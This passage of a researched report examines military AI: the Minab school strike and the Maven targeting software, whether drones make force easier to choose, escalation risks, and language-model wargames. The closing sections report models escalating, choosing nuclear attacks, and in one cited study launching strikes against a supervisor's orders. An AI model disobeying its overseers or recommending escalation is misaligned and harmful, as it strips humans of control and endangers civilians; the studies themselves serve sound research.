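Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 180. Most of the higher figures date from the first weeks, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes an Iranian-American journalist who pointed out that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed them. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives a later, more detailed count by the prosecutor in Minab. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission gave its own total in September.

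| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian health officials, early March, in ProPublica | Over 165 | Most of the dead under 12 |
| Iranian government, March, in Fox News | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Minab prosecutor, April, in DeCamp | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Klare, May | Over 170 | Most of the dead |
| UN mission, September, in Hindustan Times | More than 150 | Not given |
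| Bloomberg, September, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's count is the most useful because he itemised it: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. He is an official of a government at war, but his count is lower than that government's earlier claims, so deliberate inflation is less likely. The number of boys also suggests that the common description of the Minab school as a girls' school is incomplete.

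The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

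The Straits Times reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings until after the November 3 elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, and the 30 days would start only when it ends, which weakens the deadline. The Pentagon had apparently released no findings by early December.

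### Humans, software or haste

The first detailed defence of the software came less than three weeks after the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the mistake on a target list that people had built up over decades. Former officials told him that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff choose well in advance, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Software that compares images pixel by pixel could have spotted the new walls, and a web search could have found the school. Officials similarly told the New York Times that month that the mistake was "human error in wartime".

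Albergotti was right about where the error began, and later accounts from the inquiry support him on the old record and the missed changes. But his sources mostly described how such reviews normally work, rather than how this target was handled. They said reviewers would send a site for computer comparison only after noticing something odd. Nobody seems to have doubted this target, so the comparison probably would not have helped.

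The rival view is that AI sped up the campaign so much that human review became a formality. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, warned about this before the details of the inquiry emerged. The officials' account partly supports her concern, since they named both the compressed schedule and overreliance on Maven. But the White House, not the software, set the schedule when it ordered a huge opening attack. It might not have asked for so many targets, however, if its commanders had been unable to prepare them.

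One way to test both views is to ask which failures would probably still have happened if Central Command had planned the attack without Maven.

| Failure | Likely without Maven? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School still listed as a Guard facility | Yes | The record was years old |
| 2019 note never reached targeting staff | Yes | The two databases had no link |
| Old or misread images | Yes | People can make this mistake by hand |
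| Too little time to finalise targets | Partly | The White House set the pace, but Maven helped staff keep to it |
| Staff trusted software to catch stale data | No | They would have had no such software to trust |
| No civilian-harm review | Yes | Hegseth cut the teams, and planners left them out |

AI alone almost certainly did not cause the Minab strike. Four of the six failures could have happened without AI, and American forces have made comparable mistakes without Maven. In 2015 a gunship fired for over an hour at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators attributed the attack to several human and technical errors.

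Counting failures doesn't settle whether the school would have survived. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so even a smaller attack might have included Minab. But if staff could have prepared only 200 targets for the first day, they might have left a minor compound for later, and someone might have checked it again. People who spend hours on a file also have more chances to notice the date on a photograph. These are reasonable guesses, but no public evidence confirms them.

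Haste doesn't fully explain the failures either, because the missing check would have taken little time. A ten-minute search of maps and business listings for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour day for 14 people, and Central Command could probably have assigned that many. But its reviewers were confident in the classification, and some of them believed the software was already looking for problems, so they had little reason to ask for the extra day. The table understates Maven's part here, because the one failure that clearly depended on the software may also have discouraged staff from correcting the others.

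In February, headquarters appear to have used the time they saved with Maven to attack more targets, rather than to check targets more carefully as some had hoped. Commanders could have chosen otherwise with the same software, so the tempo of attacks is better understood as their decision than as a property of Maven.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function could check every target even in a rush, and it could help most where reviewers have no doubts. But it would also give officers more reason than they had in February to assume that the software had checked the target. It could identify the school only if it had access to the 2019 note, recent images or an ordinary map. The Pentagon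 could test the function by running it on the target list as it stood the day before the war.

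## Whether fewer soldiers at risk makes force easier to choose

Commanders in the Iran war used the time that Maven saved to attack more targets. Similarly, governments might fight more often if fighting becomes safer for their soldiers. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) traces this worry through a large literature and quotes Peter Singer, who argues that politicians who no longer have to send condolence letters to soldiers' families stop treating war as a serious matter.

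### Three steps and what each assumes

The argument runs like this:

1. The deaths of their own soldiers discourage leaders from starting wars and press them to end wars they have started.
2. Remote and autonomous forces reduce those deaths.
3. Leaders will therefore choose force more often, or keep using it for longer.

The first step depends on voters punishing leaders for casualties, or at least on leaders thinking they do. John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, most steeply at the start. Somalia is the other standard example, because the United States withdrew after losing 18 soldiers in one battle in 1993. But James Burk found that public support had dropped before that battle. Other researchers think voters care more about whether a war seems justified and likely to succeed than about casualties. Leaders may still act on an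 exaggerated fear of how voters will react to casualties.

Two aircraft losses in Bosnia in 1995 show why drones appeal to political leaders. Enemy forces shot down the jet of Scott O'Grady, an American pilot, and his six days in hiding became a major news story. A Predator drone shot down there that August got much less attention.

The second step assumes that the enemy can't reach the operators. That was true of crews who flew drones over Pakistan from the United States, but it is much less true in Ukraine, where Russian units hunt drone pilots. An enemy who can't reach the soldiers may attack civilians instead.

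The third step works only if soldiers' deaths were what held leaders back. Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger one would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the stronger state (60 minus 20) and 20 to the weaker (40 minus 20), so both do better with any deal that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80. If drones cut the stronger state's losses to 5, it will hold out for at least 55, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40 to 25. Peace is still possible, but the weaker state has to concede more and there is less room for either side to misjudge the other.

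### Paul Kahn and riskless war

The legal scholar Paul Kahn makes a separate moral objection, which would apply even if drones never caused an extra war. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), he argues that the traditional justification for killing in combat depends on each side putting the other at risk. In *War Between Corporate Subjects* (Library of Social Science, 2015), he writes that it is "the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". Without mutual risk, he thinks, war has to become policing, which needs different institutions and different rules about when to shoot. The paradox is that every army has good reasons to protect its soldiers, but an army that removed all risk to them would lose its justification for killing.

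The usual reply is that nobody owes an unjust attacker a fair fight. A police marksman who shoots a gunman outside a school does nothing wrong by staying out of range. In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar sets out Michael Walzer's view that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. The target may be threatening a village rather than a drone's crew, so the crew's safety doesn't settle whether they may shoot.

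This reply answers the claim that one-sided killing is always wrong. It is weaker against Kahn's claim about policing, because a police marksman has to know that the particular person he shoots is dangerous, and should arrest him if possible. From 2008, the United States also used drones in Pakistan to attack groups of unidentified armed men because they behaved like militants. A police force would probably not be allowed to do that.

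Protecting soldiers can also shift danger onto civilians. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that NATO killed more civilians in Kosovo in 1999 than it would have by flying lower and sending ground forces. Drones can partly avoid this trade-off because they can fly low without endangering a pilot.

### What the survey experiments found

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make Americans more willing to support attacks. In one experiment, a representative sample chose between pairs of planned attacks that varied randomly in weapon, target's rank, aim, chance of success, risk to civilians and foreign opinion. People preferred drone strikes to ground troops, but the difference between drones and crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. A good chance of success or a high risk to civilians affected people's choices more than whether the attack used drones or ground troops.

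In another experiment, people read a mock news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The researchers ran it with a representative sample of 1,000 US adults and with 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. If 40 per cent of people fully supported the drone strike, for example, about 32 per cent would fully support the paratroopers. Drones and crewed aircraft again got similar support.

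People expected fewer American casualties from drones than from paratroopers, but a similar chance of success and similar harm to civilians. This fits the idea that they preferred drones because drones keep soldiers safe. However, they had been told in the drone story that no Americans would be at risk.

A third experiment tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. This time the Americans were planning to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and the story described the alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, as either likely or unlikely to work. A good alternative made people between 10 and 20 per cent less likely to support the attack, whichever weapon was involved. This counts against moral hazard, because if drones made force seem to have no downside, people who read about a drone strike shouldn't have cared whether there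 was a good alternative.

Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones don't create this moral hazard, but they tested whether drones make peaceful options irrelevant. The lower-threshold argument only requires that drones make those options somewhat less attractive. In the experiment, a good peaceful alternative reduced support for using drones slightly less than it reduced support for using ground troops. With only about 380 people reading about each weapon, the experiment couldn't distinguish such a modest difference from chance.

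Drones' advantage over ground troops in public support may come partly from what people assume about a conflict when they learn which weapon will be used. Someone who reads that leaders plan to use drones might infer that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, and judge the conflict differently. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) removed this clue in three experiments by telling people that the weapon was chosen because of the weather. Support for drones and for ground troops then did not differ.

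Walsh's conclusions have become more cautious. He concluded from an earlier experiment, described by Lawfare, that drones may well change how Americans think about using force, although the prospect of civilian deaths seemed to reduce support even more than that of American military deaths.

These experiments give little support to the claim that removing the pilot from an aircraft makes voters much keener on war. One reason may be that American pilots were already fairly safe against enemies with few ways to shoot them down. If voters' resistance to war fell, much of the fall probably came earlier, when American forces gained control of the air. Ground robots could matter more than drones, because support in the original experiments was weaker for sending ground troops, but none of these experiments asked people about an invasion by robots.

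### From voters to governments

Opinion surveys can't show what governments do. The safety of drone crews probably made the US campaign in Pakistan politically possible, but it doesn't explain why the number of strikes rose and fell, because the crews were equally safe throughout. The United States carried out four strikes in 2007, about 36 in 2008, 122 in 2010 and about 48 in 2012. The rules did change during that period. Washington loosened them in early 2008 to allow attacks on unidentified men, and tightened them again from 2012 after criticism of civilian deaths.

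No published study seems to measure directly whether governments use force more after they acquire armed drones. The closest, *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022), covers 18 countries between 2001 and 2019. It found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism, but it measured attacks that these countries suffered, not force that they used. A study of force would also have to account for the possibility that governments buy drones because they already expect to fight.

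Some evidence bears on whether remote campaigns might last longer. Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* describes research by Anouk Rigterink on 137 strikes aimed at individual leaders in Pakistan. She compared groups whose leader was hit with groups whose leader escaped, reasoning that the outcome was essentially luck. If killing leaders does lead to more terrorism, as the title suggests, each strike could create a reason for the next. Amy Zegart is more positive about endurance, arguing in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that a state with drones can threaten another at very low cost to itself, which might let it get its way without a large attack.

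Strikes on armed groups provide little evidence about war between states. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that countries had mostly used armed drones away from high-intensity battlefields, often secretly and with the host government's acquiescence. That was already a poor description of Ukraine, but it fits the American campaigns on which most of this research is based. Unlike the Pakistani Taliban, another state might be able to bomb an air base in Nevada, and it could also shoot down the drones, attack ships or cut off trade. Leaders would therefore still have to expect heavy losses, even if the first attack put none of their soldiers at risk.

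Removing the pilot could matter more to voters in such a conflict, because a pilot would be in real danger. CNAS, a Washington think tank, asked 259 Americans about sending aircraft into a potentially hostile area and shooting down an adversary's forces. Whether the aircraft had crews clearly affected their answers, though this was a small convenience sample.

Researchers also disagree about how much drones matter in wars between states. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, argued in 2016 that drones would rarely win such wars because air defences could destroy them. Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* replies that they played a dominant role in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and that cheap drones make conflict tempting. The war in Ukraine has shown that drones can be central to a major war, but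 frontline units there are still desperately short of soldiers. A leader might still start such a war in the mistaken belief that it would be bloodless.

### Killing through a screen

Some critics say that distance makes killing feel like a game. This is a claim about the people who fire, so it could be true even if leaders were as reluctant as ever to go to war.

Studies of drone crews' mental health mostly count against it. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier mental health problems, they found similar rates of diagnosis and counselling in the two groups. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 drone operators they surveyed had symptoms meeting the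 criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder.

One likely reason for drone crews' distress is that they may watch a man for days, see him with his family, kill him and then stay to look at the result, whereas a bomber pilot may be miles away before the smoke clears. But long shifts can also cause distress, and some pilots may hide symptoms to keep flying. Neither study measured moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow from taking part in something one believes was wrong. Even if operators suffer after a strike, they may not have been more careful before it.

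These findings may not apply to someone who supervises many weapons. A person watching 20 drones has at most three minutes an hour for each, too little to get to know anyone on the screen. The commander who launched four munitions at the orchard might never see the howitzer's crew. She might find the launch easier and suffer less from it, or she might feel responsible for deaths she had no real chance to prevent. The studies can't show which is more likely, because drone crews in those years generally controlled one aircraft at a time.

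### Replacement or addition

Cheap, low-risk attacks could reduce violence if they replace larger ones. The CIA wanted to arm the Predator drone partly because a cruise missile fired at Osama bin Laden would have had to travel hundreds of miles, giving him time to leave and bystanders time to arrive. The drone's missile was smaller and could reach him sooner. Drones can also replace a military presence. The MIT Center for International Studies cites the 2022 killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, after American troops had left Afghanistan, as proof that the United States can still fight terrorism there from a distance.

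Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun argue that drones make major wars less likely and small ones easier, so drones could replace some uses of force while adding others. In Pakistan, much of the drone campaign seems to have added force rather than replaced it. It's hard to believe that the United States would have sent crewed bombers or ground troops into the country 122 times in 2010.

Counting drone strikes can't settle whether putting fewer soldiers at risk makes force easier to choose. Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* gives 4,957 recorded strikes worldwide in 2023, up from 421 in 2018. Deaths rose by only 168 per cent, to just over 3,000, so average deaths per strike fell from about 2.7 to 0.6. Some of these strikes may have replaced shells or bombs that would have killed more people, while others may have hit targets that nobody would otherwise have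 attacked.

Researchers would need to count every use of force, whatever the weapon. Suppose a government carries out 100 air strikes and ground raids a year, then acquires drones and launches 60 drone strikes a year. If its other attacks fall to 40, the drone strikes have replaced 60 of them, but if the other attacks stay at 100, the total has risen by 60. Comparing the government with similar ones that have no drones would help to show whether the total rose because the enemy had become more active.

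The strongest evidence would come from a government losing its drones for an unrelated reason, such as a host country closing an air base. If the government then stops attacking, the drones had made force easier to choose, whereas if it sends crewed aircraft against the same targets, the drones had been a substitute for those aircraft.

Researchers would have to count the harm as well as the attacks. Enemark points out that even if AI weapons did less unjust harm in each incident, more violence overall could outweigh the benefit. If a new weapon halved civilian deaths per attack but led a government to attack three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent.

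## Whether these systems make crises escalate

Much escalation is unintended, because each side in a crisis reacts to what it thinks the other is doing, and a government can end up in a war it had decided against. An article from NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from an event nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts deliberately but misjudges how the other will interpret the action. For example, a drone that strays across a border could cause accidental escalation, while moving armed robots to the border as a precaution could cause inadvertent escalation if the neighbouring government mistakes the move for preparations for an attack.

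Autonomous and remotely operated forces could make escalation more likely because they leave less time to correct errors, can interact with an enemy's machines in ways nobody planned, may give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and may make it harder to show resolve. They could also calm a crisis, because a government has less reason to retaliate for a lost machine than for a lost crew.

### Less time to catch a mistake

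In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and a system that responded automatically would have left him no time to intervene.

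Suppose that staff need 10 minutes to find out that a report of an attack is false. If their forces wait 15 minutes before firing back, the mistake harms nobody. But if an automated defence fires back after 20 seconds, staff learn the truth more than nine minutes too late. By then the other side may have replied with a real attack, and correcting the original error would no longer stop the fighting.

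Enemark argues that if AI speeds up attack and defence beyond what people can comprehend, conflicts would be more likely to escalate quickly. In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single wargame shows that this is plausible, but not how likely it is. The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If an opposing ship slowed down and turned away, a captain might take it as an offer to stop, but a weapon with a target profile for warships would still detect a warship within range.

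Speed can also help prevent escalation. Software that exposed a false report in two minutes instead of ten would leave a leader less time to act on it by mistake. The risk of escalation grows when armies speed up their firing more than their checking of reports.

### Flash wars

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common fear of "flash wars", which opposing machines would start before people could intervene. The comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when a large automated sale of stock-index futures hit an already nervous American market. Trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, with much of the fall occurring within minutes. The futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the market soon recovered most of the loss.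 Many of the programs had probably worked as intended, but the way they interacted caused the trouble.

Uncrewed patrol boats from two navies could start a battle even if each navy's rules were reasonable by themselves. Suppose one navy's boats approach any unknown vessel to within 300 metres to identify it, while the other's treat anything that comes within 500 metres as an attacker and open fire. If the first navy's boats return fire, the two sides will fight the first time they meet. Neither navy could discover this by testing its own boats, because it doesn't know the other's rules.

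In the stock market, an exchange could stop everyone at once, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most absurd trades. Nobody can stop two hostile navies at once or undo a sinking. But fighting at sea is slower than trading because boats need time to reach each other, and they run out of ammunition. A clash between them becomes a war only if one side sends more forces, which is normally a human decision. A flash skirmish therefore seems much more likely than a flash war, unless governments also let long-range missiles respond automatically. Each navy could make a skirmish less dangerous by requiring its boats to withdraw and wait for orders after one burst of return fire.

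### When striking first pays

Fear of being attacked can start a war that neither side wants. Suppose a government thinks its rival may be about to attack. If it strikes first, it loses 100. If it waits, it loses 150 in an attack and nothing otherwise. If it puts the chance of attack at *p*, its average loss from waiting is 150 × *p*. This exceeds the loss from striking first once *p* passes 67 per cent.

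Autonomous weapons could make being struck first more damaging. A large enough swarm might destroy aircraft, radars and command posts before their crews could move them. If the damage rises from 150 to 400, the threshold for striking first falls to 100 ÷ 400, or 25 per cent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent would have waited before but now strikes, even though it is no more aggressive.

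| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 150 | 67% |
| Swarms make a surprise attack worse | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| Swarms also make striking cheaper | 50 | 400 | 12.5% |
| Forces are scattered and hard to find | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| The victim can still retaliate heavily | 380 | 400 | 95% |

The rival can do the same calculation. If it knows that the government's threshold has dropped to 25 per cent, it has more reason to expect an attack and so more reason to launch its own. The government can work this out too, which raises its estimate of *p* again. Two sides that each began by putting the risk at 20 per cent could push each other's estimates past the threshold.

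The basic example leaves out retaliation, which matters most between nuclear powers. The last row shows that attacking a country that can strike back after a surprise attack is nearly as bad for the attacker as being attacked. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on such second-strike forces. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that faster analysis and more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. That belief alone could push a government into drastic steps, even if an enemy still couldn't find its submarines.

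The calculation also allows only two choices, while a real government could disperse its aircraft, raise its alert level or call its rival. It leaves out what the government might learn by waiting another day. It assumes that leaders know *p*, though they are usually guessing, and it gives no weight to law, allies or the people a first strike would kill.

The costs are invented, and cheap drones could raise or lower them. Hundreds of small launch crews are harder to destroy in one attack than a single airfield, so an army with such crews has less to lose by waiting. The row with a threshold of 91 per cent represents this case.

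### Threats with nobody aboard

A government that sends soldiers to defend an ally shows its commitment partly by putting them in danger. The strategist Thomas Schelling made this point about the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. The garrison couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. A garrison of robots would show less commitment. RAND warned in a 2020 report that autonomous and uncrewed systems could affect America's ability to assure allies of its commitment. A rival might test a promise it would have believed if soldiers' lives had been at risk, and each side would learn how determined the other was only after the shooting began.

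Automation can also make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats seemed to be more credible because they reduced human control. A leader may back down at the last moment, while a machine set to retaliate would carry out the threat. But the machine would also retaliate if its sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile launch. A government that automated retaliation to restore its credibility would give up the time it needs to catch such a false alarm.

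### Losing a machine

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive American surveillance drone. Relations were already tense because President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, but no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the aircraft being a drone, since starting a war to avenge a person is very different from starting one to avenge equipment.

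Trump's explanation partly supports this. He said he called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill about 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. But he gave two reasons, the empty aircraft and the 150 deaths, so nobody can tell whether he would have gone ahead if the strike had threatened only a few people. By his account, the United States had also come within minutes of attacking over the loss of a machine. And governments sometimes hold back even when a pilot dies. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a Soviet missile killed the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and President Kennedy decided not to retaliate.

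A controlled comparison is more useful than either case. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through almost identical crises in which an opponent shot down one of their side's aircraft. Some groups were told that the aircraft was a drone, and others that it had a crew. He wrote in War on the Rocks that the drones contributed to less escalation and a more stable crisis, an effect he calls "remote-controlled restraint". He also ran a survey experiment as a check on the wargames.

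Only the aircraft differed between the two versions, so this experiment is much better evidence about drones than the RAND wargame or the Global Hawk case. But it covers only the loss of a drone, not the damage a drone does. If a drone kills 20 soldiers, their government has as many deaths to avenge as if a pilot had dropped the bomb. The players also knew that nobody had really died, which could have helped them stay calm in either version.

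In a later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government that wants to answer a provocation can shoot down a drone, which is more forceful than a protest and less dangerous than killing a crew. That gives both sides more points at which to stop escalating, but they may also use the lower rungs more often. In an earlier abstract of the wargame study, Lin-Greenberg argues that replacing crewed aircraft with drones leads states to use force more often but helps limit escalation during crises.

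The overall effect depends on whether drones increase the number of incidents proportionally more than they reduce the chance that each one escalates. Suppose that ten incidents a year involve crewed aircraft and each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to serious fighting, an average of one a year. If drones cut the chance to 2 per cent, serious fighting would become more frequent only if there were more than 50 incidents a year. The wargames measured what happens after an incident, so they don't show how often incidents would occur.

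### The first language-model wargames

People made all the decisions in those wargames, but other researchers have given the decisions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These experiments are about a different danger, which comes from AI that advises people. RAND has pointed out that an AI could give advice on escalation without being connected to nuclear launchers, and the experts it convened in 2018 worried about commanders acting on advice from AI assistants that had received wrong information.

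Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model controlled eight invented countries for 14 days. Each copy could send messages and take up to three actions a day, chosen from 27 that ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 simulations in all.

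All the models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. They kept building up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time, and its output once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear attacks made up only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions, but eight leaders take hundreds of actions in two weeks, so GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per neutral simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

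Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave some of the countries aims that conflicted with the existing order, so those countries had reasons to fight even in the neutral scenario. They suspect the models learned to escalate from academic writing, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate, but they didn't test this.

A second study, *Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president as a carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. On their first move, the teams set rules for a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and planned a response. Teams could choose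 from 21 actions across the two moves, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, in 80 games for each version of the set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The differences were not all towards greater aggression. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI weapon choose targets. Payne later summarised the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people, a stronger claim than these results support.

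The models also responded oddly to instructions. Describing every player as a pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. When the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. It may have been reacting to another of the priorities, protecting American lives, which ranked higher.

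In this study, the researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither difference significantly changed the rules the experts set for it. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it's worrying if experienced people give an unreliable weapon about as much freedom as a reliable one.

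All these models are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including models built to reason at length before answering. Some of the 12 launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

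### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, published the results of a more elaborate set of games in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers or ranks. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, without telling the opponent. Nine games could run for up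 to 40 turns, and the other 12 had an earlier deadline.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
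| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. It reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less severe action, which the accident rule raised to all-out war. Gemini reached all-out war once, and did so deliberately.

After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

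Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne takes this as a warning that a model can look restrained in one test and behave very differently in another. He also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed.

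The rules probably encouraged escalation as well. Every game had a winner, and a model that gave up territory moved closer to losing. One scenario included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, and the briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some of the nuclear use in the table may be accidental, since Payne counts GPT-5.2's two accidental wars there.

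### One model, three results

Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of Payne's games, but two studies from August 2026 put GPT-5.2 and other models in different nuclear situations. The contrast in results shows how much they depend on the set-up.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game that made launching as attractive as possible. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. It chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 destroyed the opponent and won the game with no possible retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians and stated that the model's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every situation and language tested.

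Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, even though the strategic situation was the same each time. When its side was already certain to win, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the English prompt produced a rate of 37 per cent.

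*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 short scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

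| Study | Models | Size | Permitted actions | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | 27 | 0% to about 7% of actions |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 | 80 games per set-up, and 48 human teams | 21 | Not an option |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | 30 | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | About 3,240 single decisions | 11 levels | 0% to 100% of runs |
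| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | 5 in escalation scenarios | Under 2% of escalation answers |

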